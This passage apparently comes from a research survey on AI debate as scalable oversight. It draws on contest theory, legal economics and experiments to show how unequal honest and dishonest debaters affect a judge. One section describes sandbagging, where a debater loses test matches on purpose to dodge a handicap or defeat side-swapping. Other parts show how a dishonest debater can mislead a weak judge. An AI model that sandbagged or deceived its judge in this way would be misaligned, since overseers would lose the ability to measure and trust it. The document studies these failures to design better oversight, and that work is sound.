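Length limits also make honest criticism harder. A counterexample takes one line, but an error in the logic of a long proof may take several paragraphs to explain to a judge who couldn't have found it on their own. Kenton and colleagues concede that their limits kept the critic from explaining subtle errors fully, even when a longer explanation could plausibly have helped the judge. They would prefer a protocol, or a stronger judge, that allowed longer critiques without inviting abuse.

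A length limit can hurt the honest side more, because refuting a claim usually takes more words than making one. Suppose a false claim takes 15 words and a proper refutation takes 50. With 150 words each, the dishonest side can make ten claims and the honest side can refute three. If the judge rejects a whole case over one exposed lie, the honest side only needs to refute the clearest one, but a judge who counts unanswered claims will favor the dishonest side.

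Even with more space, a critic may identify the correct answer and still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic, Bob, separately, using the correct answers, while keeping Alice fixed. Bob learned to classify solutions fairly well as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge didn't change its first assessment readily enough.

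### Visible words and hidden reasoning

The word limits in Kenton and colleagues' experiment applied only to what Bob showed the judge. Both debaters could first reason privately at any length, and neither the opponent nor the judge saw that reasoning. A stronger debater can therefore respond to a limit on visible words by reasoning more about which words to use.

In a 2006 comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Kaplan and Wettstein pointed out that people can usually get round a spending cap at some extra cost. The University of Oregon, for example, kept to strict rules on recruiting athletes but spent $3 million on a football locker room. If both rivals face the same costs of getting round a cap, they showed, the cap doesn't change either rival's chance of winning or how much they spend in total. It only moves spending away from what the cap covers. Similarly, if both debaters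 could get round a length limit equally easily, the judge would read shorter arguments, but each side would win as often as before.

Che and Gale replied in the same year that such a cap can still make the rivals more evenly matched if the stronger one relies more on whatever the cap restricts. A limit on visible words should therefore weaken a debater whose advantage comes from writing more, even if its private reasoning is unlimited. It should do little against a debater whose advantage is better reasoning, because that makes the remaining words more effective.

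The effect of a cap also depends on the kind of penalty for breaking it. Che and Gale found that fines make no difference, because a lobbyist who raises money cheaply also pays fines cheaply. A penalty that hurts both sides equally, such as prison, reduces the stronger side's advantage. Deducting reward points is closer to this second kind, since a strong model loses as many points as a weak one.

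Developers could instead limit the hidden reasoning, but this might hurt the honest side more. A critic has to work through a problem to find a real error in the solution, but it can invent a false one with little reasoning. The critics in Wells and colleagues' study had little room to reason and turned to false objections, though the easy problems may explain that equally well. Nobody seems to have tested the two limits separately, by fixing the number of visible words while changing how much each side can reason.

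In Khan and colleagues' tournament, one copy of GPT-3.5-Turbo gained an advantage over another by generating more candidate arguments. An equal limit on candidates would remove that advantage, but it can't make different models equal, because a stronger model gets more out of each attempt. GPT-4-Turbo stayed well ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo even when both had the same number of candidates.

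## Handicaps and head starts

Equal limits leave a stronger debater with any advantage it has in quality. An organiser who knows which debater is stronger can make the rules unequal. A handicap scales down one side's case before the judge compares the two, and a head start adds a fixed bonus to the other side's case. *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests* (Franke, Leininger and Wasser, 2016) mentions a real example of each. California gives small firms a 5% discount on their bids for highway contracts, and the University of Michigan added 20 points, out of 150, to the admission scores of minority applicants.

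### How each one changes effort

In the earlier contest for a prize of 100, before a judge with $r = 1$, one side is three times as strong as the other. Both spend 18.75, and the weaker side wins 25% of the time. If the judge counts the stronger side's case at a third of its force, the two sides compete as equals, and each spends 25 and wins half the time.

Suppose instead that the weaker side gets a head start worth 10 units of its own effort. It cuts its effort from 18.75 to 8.75, so its case has the same force as before and it still wins 25% of the time. Franke, Leininger and Wasser prove that with this kind of judge, a side that is still making an effort always uses a head start to replace its own work. To win half the time, the weaker side would need a head start of 75, and it would then write nothing at all. The judge would read only the stronger side's case, as in consultancy, with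 instructions to lean against it.

The ranking of the two instruments reverses when the judge is perfectly sharp, at least for an organiser who wants effort. The table uses the earlier example of two lobbyists who value a prize at 3 and 1. The spending totals follow from the paper's formulas, and the winning chances follow from the strategies behind those formulas.

| Rule | Total spending | Weaker side wins |
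|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 0.67 | 17% |
| Best handicap | 2.00 | 50% |
| Best head start | 2.67 | 17% |
| Best combination | 3.00 | 0% |

The head start that raises the most spending is worth 2, the difference between the two valuations. The stronger lobbyist has to spend at least 2 to have any chance, so it spends 2 more than before, while the weaker one behaves as it did. Total spending quadruples, and each lobbyist's chance of winning stays the same. The combination of handicap and head start that raises the most spending gives the weaker lobbyist such a large bonus that the stronger one must spend the full 3 to win, and it always does. If the dishonest side of a debate were the stronger one, the rule that drew out the most effort would make the dishonest side win every time.

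### Most theory aims at effort

In their survey *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023) follow the convention that contest organisers aim to maximise total effort. They note that some organisers have other goals, such as recruiters who want to find the best candidate.

Fu and Wu (2020), in *On the optimal design of biased contests*, show that with two players and a judge who makes some mistakes, the way to maximise effort is to handicap the stronger player until each wins half the time, because effort is highest in an even contest. Head starts can't improve on this. Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2013), in *Effort maximization in asymmetric contest games with heterogeneous contestants*, found that with three or more players, the best handicaps encourage weak players without equalising everyone's chances,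 and keep at least three players active. Fu and Wu add that in these contests the strongest player can end up the least likely to win.

The answer also depends on the organiser's aim. Fu and Wu find that the stronger player should keep an advantage if the organiser cares only about the winner's effort. In *Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2023) let the organiser also decide what players learn about the prize. They likewise find that offsetting the players' differences maximises total effort but isn't the best rule for every objective.

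The two-player rule would make a debate useless for finding the truth. Being right is part of what makes a side strong, so a handicap that makes each debate an even contest cancels the advantage of being right, $t$, along with the difference in skill, $k$. Both sides would work as hard as possible, but the verdict would be as likely to be wrong as right. An organiser who wants the truth should cancel only $k$.

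### When helping the underdog backfires

Favouring the weaker side can be a mistake even for an organiser who only wants effort. Kirkegaard (2012, *Favoritism in asymmetric contests*) studied an all-pay auction in which neither bidder knows how much the other values the prize. Giving the weaker bidder a head start raises total effort, but handicapping the stronger one may not.

The 2009 draft, also titled *Favoritism in Asymmetric Contests*, explains the difference. A weak bidder who happens to value the prize highly already bids aggressively to compensate, and wins more often than the effort-maximising rule would allow. Handicapping the stronger bidder makes this worse. A head start matters only when both bidders place little value on the prize, which is when the weak bidder wins too rarely.

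In one of the draft's examples, the weak bidder has a 50% chance, say, of being like the strong one, and otherwise doesn't want the prize. The strong bidder doesn't know whether it has a rival, so it bids less than an equally keen weak bidder would. It is then best to handicap the *weak* bidder by counting its bids for half. A debate would resemble this if a critic often had no objection to make and the other side came to rely on that.

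When two bidders are very unequal, Kirkegaard finds that the weak one should get both a head start and a handicap. Canada's social science research council similarly combined the two when scoring grant applications. An established researcher's record counted for 60% of the score and the new proposal for 40%, while a recent graduate could have the weights reversed. The established researcher therefore had a head start from past work but gained less from improving the proposal.

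Helping a weak contestant can even backfire. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) shows that lowering the weaker contestant's costs can leave it worse off when effort changes the value of the prize as well as the chance of winning it. For example, when two lobbyists donate to the same candidate, each donation makes the candidate more likely to take office, and so makes the candidate's favour more valuable to both lobbyists. Most debates have a fixed reward, but a developer who paid the winner more for a high-quality exchange would make the prize depend on effort in the same way.

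### Levelling when nobody knows who is lying

The organiser of a debate may know which debater is stronger, from past results or the models' sizes, but doesn't know which one is lying. A handicap on the stronger debater therefore helps the honest side if that debater is lying and hurts it otherwise.

Suppose honesty is assigned at random, with $t = 2$ and $r = 1$, and one debater is three times as capable as the other. The truth wins 40% of the time when the honest side is weaker ($k = 3$) and 86% when it is stronger ($k = 1/3$), an average of 63%. If the judge gives the stronger debater's case a third of its usual weight, the truth wins 67% of the time whichever side is honest.

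Levelling raises the average by four points, because it loses 19 points in the favourable debates and gains 27 in the unfavourable ones. The average gain grows with the capability gap. Against a debater ten times as capable, the average without a handicap is 56%, so levelling adds almost 11 points.

This holds for any gap in skill, provided that being right is an advantage. Write $a$ for $t^r$ and $b$ for $k^r$, where $k$ is now the stronger debater's capability divided by the weaker one's. Without a handicap, the truth wins with probability $a/(a+b)$ in half of the debates and $ab/(ab+1)$ in the other half. With one that exactly cancels $k$, it wins with probability $a/(a+1)$. Putting the difference over a common denominator gives

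$$\frac{a}{a+1}-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{a+b}+\frac{ab}{ab+1}\right)=\frac{a\,(a-1)\,(b-1)^2}{2\,(a+1)(a+b)(ab+1)}.$$

Every factor on the right is positive except $a - 1$, which has the same sign as $t - 1$, and $(b-1)^2$, which is zero only when the advocates are equally strong. Levelling therefore helps when $t$ is above 1 and hurts when $t$ is below 1. When the truth is hard to argue for, the honest side wins more often if it sometimes has the stronger advocate. With $t = 0.5$ and the same threefold gap, it wins 37% of debates without a handicap and 33% with one.

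The formula also covers handicaps of the wrong size if $b$ is the remaining gap. When $t$ is above 1, the best handicap cancels the gap exactly, but a rough one still helps. If the organiser thinks the stronger debater is six times as capable as its opponent, but it is really only three times as capable, the handicap leaves it half as capable and the truth wins 65% of the time. In this example, a handicap does harm only if it divides the strength of the stronger debater's case by more than 9, the square of the true ratio.

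Which debater is dishonest may not be random. A developer might worry that the more capable model is also more likely to deceive, which would strengthen the case for levelling. In the example, a full handicap helps if the stronger debater is the dishonest one in more than 42% of debates.

### Head starts counted in wins

An organiser can also split a question into parts, hold a separate debate on each, and let the weaker side win overall with fewer parts. Fan and colleagues work out which rule of this kind maximises total effort. In their example with seven parts, if the stronger side wins each part 65% of the time, it should need five wins while the weaker side needs three. By the binomial formula, this cuts the stronger side's chance of overall victory from 80% under majority rule to 53%, so the effort-maximising rule again makes the contest nearly even.

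They also consider rules that treat both sides alike, which an organiser could use without knowing who is stronger. The best of these gives the whole prize to a side that wins by a large enough margin and otherwise splits it. With an odd number of parts, such a rule does not reduce effort as long as one side's costs are no more than about seven times the other's. But the theory covers only very unresponsive judges. With seven parts, $r$ can be at most 1/7, and a side that wins 65% of parts before such a judge has costs about 1/76 of its rival's.

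We need a different calculation to tell whether a head start in wins helps the truth. In the earlier example, with $t = 2$, a threefold gap and $r = 1$, suppose that both debaters fill the same word limit, the same side is honest on all seven parts, and the seven verdicts are independent.

| Wins the stronger side needs | Truth wins if the honest side is weaker | Truth wins if the honest side is stronger | Average |
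|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 29% | 99% | 64% |
| 5 of 7 | 58% | 93% | 76% |
| 6 of 7 | 84% | 74% | 79% |
| 7 of 7 | 97% | 34% | 66% |

Splitting the question into seven parts and taking an ordinary majority hardly improves on a single debate, because the side that is ahead usually wins most of the seven verdicts. Requiring the stronger side to win six of the seven raises the average by 15 points. A handicap that cancels the gap in each verdict does slightly better, at 83%. Real verdicts on parts of one question would be less independent than these, so the gains would be smaller.

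### Ways to apply a handicap

Nobody can tell a judge to feel a third as persuaded. But if the judge states a probability, developers can correct it afterwards by dividing the odds in favour of the stronger side by $k^r$, so that 6 to 1 becomes 2 to 1. (A judge could also make this kind of allowance in its own reasoning, which leaves the rules unchanged.)

Another option is to give the weaker side more computation. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, choosing from 16 candidate arguments instead of writing one raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's rating by about 214 points, slightly more than its deficit against GPT-4-Turbo when both chose from 16. However, the two figures come from different sets of judges, and nobody tested GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 candidates against GPT-4-Turbo with one. Extra attempts also don't help a debater that can't find the flaw in its opponent's argument in any of them.

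An extra round may be a better use of the same resources, as the solver's rebuttal in Kenton and colleagues' experiment suggests. An organiser can also let the weaker side speak last, which is an advantage, or cancel that advantage by running each debate in both orders.

### The burden of proof

In Kirkegaard's definition, a side has a head start if it would win when neither side does anything. A burden of proof gives the opposing side a head start, because the side that carries the burden loses if nobody offers evidence. The organiser assigns the burden by role and doesn't need to know who is stronger.

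Suppose an AI proposes an answer, a critic attacks it, and the critic gets a fixed bonus equal to twice the force of the weaker debater's case for a falsehood. Half of the proposals are correct, the stronger debater proposes half the time, and the other numbers are as before. The bonus lowers the share of wrong proposals that the judge accepts from 37% to 27%, but it also lowers the share of correct ones from 63% to 48%. Among accepted proposals, the share that are correct barely rises, from 63% to 64%. The bonus mostly makes the judge reject more proposals, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much damage as rejecting a correct one. That might well be true when an AI system proposes changes to security software.

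A burden of proof is more useful when it falls harder on bad arguments than on good ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol with this property. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each a probability. The prover must then identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate an error, the estimator wins, so a dishonest prover gains nothing from an argument too tangled for anyone to check.

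The burden on the prover also makes some correct arguments fail. The prover needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. They accept this loss because the protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. The burden also doesn't make up for a large gap in strength, because the estimator's guarantee requires computation comparable to the prover's. A much weaker honest estimator would still need extra resources.

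### Swapping sides

The simplest way to cancel a difference in skill is to hold the debate twice, with the debaters exchanging answers. In the running example, the judge's odds on the true answer are 6 to 1 when the stronger debater defends it and 2 to 3 when the weaker one does. Multiplying the two gives 4, and taking the square root gives 2 to 1, the same odds as between equals. The capability ratio drops out whatever its size, because it multiplies the odds in one debate and divides them in the other:

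$$\sqrt{(tk)^r \times (t/k)^r} = t^r.$$

The organiser never has to measure $k$ or even know which debater is stronger.

If the judge gives only verdicts, swapping is less powerful but still informative. The same answer wins both debates 43% of the time, and that answer is true in 80% of those cases. In the other 57%, the verdicts contradict each other, and the organiser learns that the debaters' skill probably mattered more than the answer. Breaking those ties with a coin flip leaves overall accuracy at 63%, so the benefit of swapping is knowing which verdicts to trust.

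Swapping sides works only if both debaters can argue for either answer. A model that has just written a proof can't easily attack it as vigorously, and a model reluctant to defend falsehoods will defend them badly. Swapping also requires running every debate twice.

### Measuring strength when it pays to look weak

To set a handicap, an organiser needs an estimate of the skill gap $k$ that doesn't include $t$, the advantage of being right. The organiser can get one by assigning answers at random and adjusting the handicap until the stronger debater wins half of its matches overall. That debater then wins with probability $t/(t+1)$ when it has the true answer and $1/(t+1)$ when it has the false one, which average to one half. The handicap has cancelled the skill gap, but being right still helps in each match.

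But a debater that expects a handicap has a reason to lose those test matches on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In the example, a dishonest debater three times as capable as its opponent should face a full handicap, which would give the honest side a 67% chance of winning. If it loses enough test matches to look like an equal, it faces no handicap, and the honest side's chance falls to 40%. If it loses enough to look only a third as capable as its opponent, the honest side is handicapped instead, and its chance falls to 18%.

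Side-swapping is open to the same trick. A strong debater that wants the false answer to win can argue well for it in one debate and badly for the true answer in the other. If it argues for the truth with a third of the weaker debater's skill, the combined odds on the true answer fall from 2:1 to 2:3, the same as without the swap.

Developers could make sandbagging harder in several ways. They could rate each model by its best performance on record, so that losing on purpose never lowers its rating. They could also refuse to give an advantage to a model that used more computation in training than its opponent. The model can't alter that figure, though it is a crude guide to debating skill. In training, they could set the handicap from the same debates that earn the model its reward, so that every deliberate loss reduces its reward. None of these measures would detect a model that has never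 shown its full ability, and a model that cares more about one important debate than about its rewards in hundreds of others could still lose those others on purpose.

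## How a judge can draw the right conclusion from unequal advocates

The contest formula describes a judge who takes both cases at face value. A more thoughtful judge would also ask why each side presented what it did, and what a better advocate might have found. Economists have studied such judges since the 1980s, mostly with courts in mind. In most of their models, advocates can hide evidence but can't fake it, so the truth may win more often in these models than it would in a debate between language models.

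### When both sides hold the same proof

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. Suppose a court can award damages anywhere between 0 and 100, and both parties hold an invoice proving that the loss was 60. The plaintiff will produce the invoice if the judge is inclined to award 40, and the defendant will if the judge is inclined to award 80. Whichever way the judge errs, one party gains by correcting the error, so the judge doesn't need to be clever or well informed. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, this works only if, whatever the truth is, some party wants the judge to know it.

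A debate meets that condition, because the honest side always wants the judge to know the truth. But the honest side must also be able to prove it. If the plaintiff has lost the invoice and the judge is inclined to award 40, the defendant will keep quiet.

A sceptical judge can find the truth in some cases. Suppose the judge knows that the defendant has an invoice for 0, 50 or 100, but not which. A defendant whose invoice shows 0 will produce it. Silence therefore means 50 or 100, so a defendant with an invoice for 50 will produce it too, and one who says nothing must owe 100. Economists call this unravelling. The judge learns the truth from the dishonest side alone, so the plaintiff's weakness doesn't matter.

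For this to work, the judge has to know what evidence the defendant holds. In the debate about Teena, the debater with the false answer could read the dinner scene and had good reason not to mention it. A judge who had never seen the story couldn't have noticed the omission.

### When each side reports only what helps it

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a jury that starts with a bias and treats the evidence as a random sample, although each litigant has selected the evidence that favours its own side. Froeb and Kobayashi found that this jury still reaches the decision it would reach with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

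Suppose, for example, that 70% of patients improve on a drug, and two sides debate whether most do. Both sides search patient records, but the honest side reports only improvements and the dishonest side reports only failures. If each examines 100 records, the jury hears of 70 improvements and 30 failures and correctly concludes that 70% improve. A bias can also cancel out, if the side it favours treats it as a head start and reports that much less.

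The cancellation fails when one side can gather evidence more easily. If the dishonest side examines 300 records and the honest side examines 100, the jury hears about 90 failures and 70 improvements, and concludes that only 44% of patients improve. A judge who knew how many records each side had examined could correct this, because 70 improvements in 100 records and 90 failures in 300 both imply a 70% improvement rate. Developers could log a language model's searches to get these totals, although a log wouldn't show what the model already knew.

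Judges are less vulnerable to volume if they look only at each side's best evidence. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial court that does this and compares it with a neutral investigator who averages a sample. Neither is always better. Suppose witnesses' estimates of a loss are spread evenly within 10 units of the true figure, and the judge takes the midpoint between the two sides' most extreme witnesses. If both sides interview nine witnesses, their extremes lie on average 8 units above and below the truth, so the errors cancel. If one side interviews 99 instead, its extreme lies on average 9.8 units from the truth, and the judge's average error is only 0.9 units. That error grows to 4.9 units if the weaker side can find only one witness against the other's 99.

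### What silence should tell the judge

Unravelling also breaks down if a silent party might have nothing to show. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, makes this point about an arbitrator who can't verify what the parties know. Silence is then only partial evidence of concealment, and how strong that evidence is depends on the advocate.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a formula for it. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the judge first gives to one side's answer, and $p$ the chance that this side found evidence. Let $h$ be the chance that any evidence it found is bad enough to hide, and $m$ the average probability that such hidden evidence would justify. After silence, the judge should believe the answer with probability

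$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi + p\,h\,m}{(1-p) + p\,h}.$$

A judge should be more suspicious of an advocate's silence when the advocate is better at finding evidence. Suppose the judge starts at 50%, evidence is equally likely to justify any probability from 0% to 100%, and advocates can disclose it without expense or penalty. If the silent side finds evidence half the time, the judge's belief in that side's claim should fall to 41%. It should fall to 24% if that side finds evidence 90% of the time, and to 9% if it does so 99% of the time.

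With two advocates, the judge can use this reasoning to decide where to put the burden of proof. Suppose that one of two answers is right and a document proves it, so only the debater defending that answer can have proof to show. When it is right, the stronger debater finds the document 90% of the time, and the weaker one 50% of the time. If neither produces the document, the odds are 5 to 1 that the stronger debater is wrong, and the judge should rule against it.

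| Ruling when neither side has proof | Judge correct if stronger debater is right | Judge correct if weaker debater is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the weaker debater | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Coin flip | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| For the stronger debater | 100% | 50% | 75% |

An investigator who finds the proof 70% of the time, the average for the two debaters, and otherwise flips a coin is right 85% of the time. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) proves in a richer model that hearing both sides works better than relying on an arbitrator who is on average as well informed as they are, because the adversarial procedure can allocate the burden of proof. In a 1996 draft of the same title, Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns from improving one party's information. In the example, if each debater found the proof 70% of the time, the judge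 would also be right only 85% of the time, so inequality helps a judge who knows about it.

That benefit disappears if the judge is wrong about who is stronger. A strong debater that passes for the weaker one wins whenever both sides are silent, and accuracy falls to 75%. Accuracy also falls to 75% if the stronger debater can always produce a convincing fake document, because it is then never silent and a weaker honest side wins only when it finds its own document, which happens half the time.

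Advocates often agree on the documents and argue about what they mean. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, treat a trial as a choice between rival interpretations of the evidence. An advocate who strays further from the best interpretation is less likely to win, even if the judge can't tell perfectly which interpretation fits the evidence better. This restrains a liar only as far as the judge can recognise a poor fit, and a stronger debater may be better at disguising one.

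### When disclosure is costly

Shin's result assumes that debaters can present evidence without penalty. A debater that loses reward for every extra word has to decide whether disclosing evidence is worth the penalty, and Kartik and colleagues show that an opponent can make it disclose less. If the debater withholds moderately good evidence to avoid the penalty, the judge will think worse of its answer than that evidence warrants. But the debater expects the opponent's evidence to pull the judge back towards the truth on average, so it gains less by disclosing. Both sides reason this way, and the judge can end up worse informed than with one advocate. The judge can even be worse off when an advocate becomes more likely to find evidence.

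Penalties for concealment have the opposite effect, because each side then discloses more when the other does. Kartik and colleagues give the example of a $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. In a debate, a developer could reduce a debater's reward for leaving out important evidence that its search log shows it read.

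Emons and Fluet (2016), in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, find that a judge may do better by refusing to hear one side. Suppose that both parties know the right award and that reporting it costs a party 0.1. The award lies between 0 and 1, and its likelihood rises in a straight line from each end to a peak at 0.5. If neither party reports, the judge awards 0.5 by default, so neither reports a value between 0.4 and 0.6, and the judge hears nothing in 36% of cases. If the judge bars the party that wants a high award, the judge infers a high value from the other party's silence and raises the default to 0.8. The remaining party then reports everything below 0.7, so the judge hears nothing in only 18% of cases.

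Barring one party leaves a consultancy with a suspicious judge. This works because the remaining party can't misreport the value, and it also depends on the reporting cost. *Strategic information revelation when experts compete to influence* (Bhattacharya and Mukherjee, 2013) models experts who differ in how likely they are to know the truth. Reporting is costless in that model, and barring one of the experts never helps.

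### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

So far, advocates have mostly had the evidence already and chosen whether to reveal or hide it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask who will look for evidence when pay can depend only on the final decision. Suppose that there may be evidence for each of two opposing policies, that a search for either kind costs 10 and succeeds half the time, and that the judge keeps the status quo if the evidence is balanced. An investigator earns 60 if the judge changes policy. After finding evidence for one policy, the investigator can stop and collect 60. Searching for evidence for the other policy would cost another 10 and, if it succeeded, would balance the evidence and forfeit the payment, leaving an expected 20. The investigator therefore stops, and the judge changes policy without anyone having looked for evidence on the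 other side.

Now suppose two advocates each earn 60 if their own policy wins. An advocate wins if it finds evidence and its opponent doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time when both search. Searching is then worth 15 on average to each advocate and costs 10, so both search. Like *Advocates*, *Partisan Advocates* favours partisans. It extends the theory to contracts that also depend on the information provided, and finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

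The case for two advocates depends on both having a reasonable chance of winning. If the stronger advocate finds evidence 90% of the time, a search by the weaker one gets its own policy adopted only 5% of the time, so the search is worth just 3 to that advocate. The weaker advocate stops searching, and the judge again sees only one side's evidence. The reward would have to exceed 200 to restore the incentive to search. A judge who doesn't realise that the weaker side has stopped looking will also wrongly take its silence to mean there was nothing to find.

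### A judge with limited patience

Theoretical models of AI debate also limit how much the judge can take in. In Kovařík and Carey's "feature debates", the world is a long list of facts. Both debaters know all of them, and each has $N$ turns to reveal one fact at a time. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing it. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief scores higher.

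If each debater can reveal $N$ facts and the answer depends on no more than $N$, the judge will reach the right answer, because either debater can reveal all the relevant facts alone. With one more relevant fact, the judge can end up completely wrong. Suppose each debater has three turns and the question is whether all four doors of a building are locked. They are, but the honest side can show only three of them, and the dishonest side uses its turns on irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the carpet. A judge who thinks locked doors are rare will still believe that the fourth is unlocked. If one door were unlocked, the honest side would need only one turn to show it.

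Kovařík and Carey describe two other kinds of hard question. Some, such as whether the number of locked doors is odd or even, depend on every fact at once, so each new fact can reverse the judge's opinion. Others let the dishonest side keep raising apparent problems, each of which takes the honest side one or more turns to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience.

Debate does better when each fact is a separate piece of evidence for or against the answer. Suppose the dishonest side has one good point, which multiplies the odds on its answer by 4, and the honest side has six points that each multiply the odds on the truth by 2. If the judge starts undecided and each side can make one point per turn, the false answer leads by 2 to 1 after the first turn. The odds are even after the second turn, and the truth leads by 2 to 1 after the third.

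These results assume that the honest side knows every relevant fact. If it could find only two of its six points, it would never get past even odds. Suppose the honest side has enough turns on a question like the one about the doors, but overlooks each relevant fact 10% of the time. It then finds all the facts 59% of the time when there are five, and 35% when there are ten. The model also leaves out lies, on the grounds that an opponent would point them out and the judge could check, but a weaker opponent may not notice them. Kovařík and Carey expect stronger debaters to win some debates in which the question favours the weaker side. They suggest studying this by giving two copies of the same debating algorithm different computing budgets.

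They also propose reversing the speaking order, a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If this changes the result much, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. But the test can't detect every failure. In the example with separate pieces of evidence, speaking order makes no difference, even if the honest side misses most of its points.

### Rules that reward having more evidence

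Heckett and Conitzer let the judge choose the rule for picking a winner. In their example, a politician asks two economists whether past increases in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity. One economist has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8. The politician has time to check only four from each. Both can supply four, so the politician can't tell from the cases who has more.

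The politician can solve this by announcing in advance a random ranking of everything either economist might submit. Whoever submits the higher-ranked item wins. The economist with more cases is more likely to hold the highest-ranked one, so the wrong side's chance of winning is only its share of all possible submissions. If each economist submits one case, that share is 8 out of 40, or 20%. If they submit sets of four, the better-supported economist can form 35,960 sets and the other only 70, so the wrong side wins 0.2% of the time.

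If both economists know which cases the other can use, another rule is even more accurate. The politician randomly highlights about one in 220 of the possible sets for each economist, and a highlighted set beats any set that isn't highlighted. When both submit highlighted sets, the politician uses a table of randomly chosen winners to decide between them. The better-supported economist has about 162 highlighted sets and the other usually has none, so the better-supported one can almost always find a set that beats anything the opponent might submit. Heckett and Conitzer show that this rule can be at least 99.99% accurate.

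Such rules measure how many arguments a debater can find, which may differ from how many exist. The table shows what happens under the ranking rule when the honest side overlooks some of its 32 cases and the dishonest side finds all 8 of its own.

| Cases the honest side finds | Truth wins, one case each | Truth wins, four cases each |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 16 | 67% | 96% |
| 10 | 56% | 75% |
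| 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 43% | 18% |

Like a sharper judge, a rule that requires sets of four increases the lead of whichever side is ahead. The honest side can miss half of its cases and still nearly always win, but if it finds fewer than its opponent, the rule strongly favors the dishonest side. The highlighting rule also requires the honest side to work out what its opponent could submit, which a weaker debater may be unable to do.

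Heckett and Conitzer prove that when neither side can see the other's options, in some cases every rule has an error rate of at least half the ratio of the losing side's options to the winning side's. That is 12.5% when the winning side has four times as many options. They also prove that even deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

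### Murder trials in Philadelphia

Courts offer some evidence on whether real judges and juries adjust for unequal advocates. From April 1993, Philadelphia assigned every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to its public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers for the others. Because the city assigned defendants in turn, the cases in the two groups should have been equally strong on average. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) uses this assignment to compare the two groups' outcomes from 1994 to 2005.

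Public defenders lowered their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, their chance of a life sentence by 62% and their expected time in prison by 24%. The overall number of charges on which courts convicted defendants didn't differ, which suggests the lawyers mainly affected how serious the convictions were. When Anderson and Heaton applied the methods of earlier studies, which lacked random assignment, the lawyer seemed to matter far less.

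Much of the difference probably came from preparation. The public defenders put two lawyers on each case, added investigators when needed, and had their own budget for expert witnesses, while appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for that money. Judges and lawyers told Anderson and Heaton that these and other features of the system made appointed lawyers less likely to prepare as well as the public defenders did.

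Anderson and Heaton couldn't tell which verdicts were correct, so the better lawyers may have helped guilty defendants as well as innocent ones. The gap in conviction rates also doesn't prove that juries took the evidence at face value. A jury that fully allowed for each lawyer's preparation would be equally confident of guilt on average in both groups, but it could still convict at different rates because it convicts only when it is very confident. Even so, effects this large make it unsafe to assume that a judge will correct for a weak advocate.

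Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, argue that the adversarial system can produce large inequalities because each party's wealth limits its investigation, whereas the state controls all the spending under the inquisitorial system. The organiser of an AI debate pays for both sides' searches, so it can control what each side spends while keeping two advocates.

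## Experiments on weak judges and strong debaters

Judges and juries in Philadelphia could follow both lawyers' arguments, but when AI systems debate work that people can't do themselves, the judge may be less capable than either side. Several experiments have tested such judges, nearly all with the same model arguing both sides.

### Separate ratings for judges and debaters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, gave each language model two Elo ratings, one as an overseer and one as the system being overseen. In debate, the overseer is the judge, and a single model plays both debaters. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, $g$, which they measured roughly by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

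They expected skill at any such game to follow a line with three pieces. Below some level $g_1$, a model can't play at all and its rating is flat. Above a higher level $g_2$, it has nothing left to learn. In between, each point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill:

$$E(g) = E_{\min} + \alpha\,[\max(0,\,g-g_1) - \max(0,\,g-g_2)].$$

They tested whether this shape holds in a counting game where players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who stops on 1, 6, 11 and 16 always wins, so a model that has learned this can't improve further.

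On TruthfulQA, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. Two other question sets gave similar results, and on a fourth both ratings were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge can withstand extremely persuasive debaters. But the same model argued both sides, so $k$ stayed at 1 however persuasive the model was. We therefore can't infer from these results what would happen if only the dishonest side improved.

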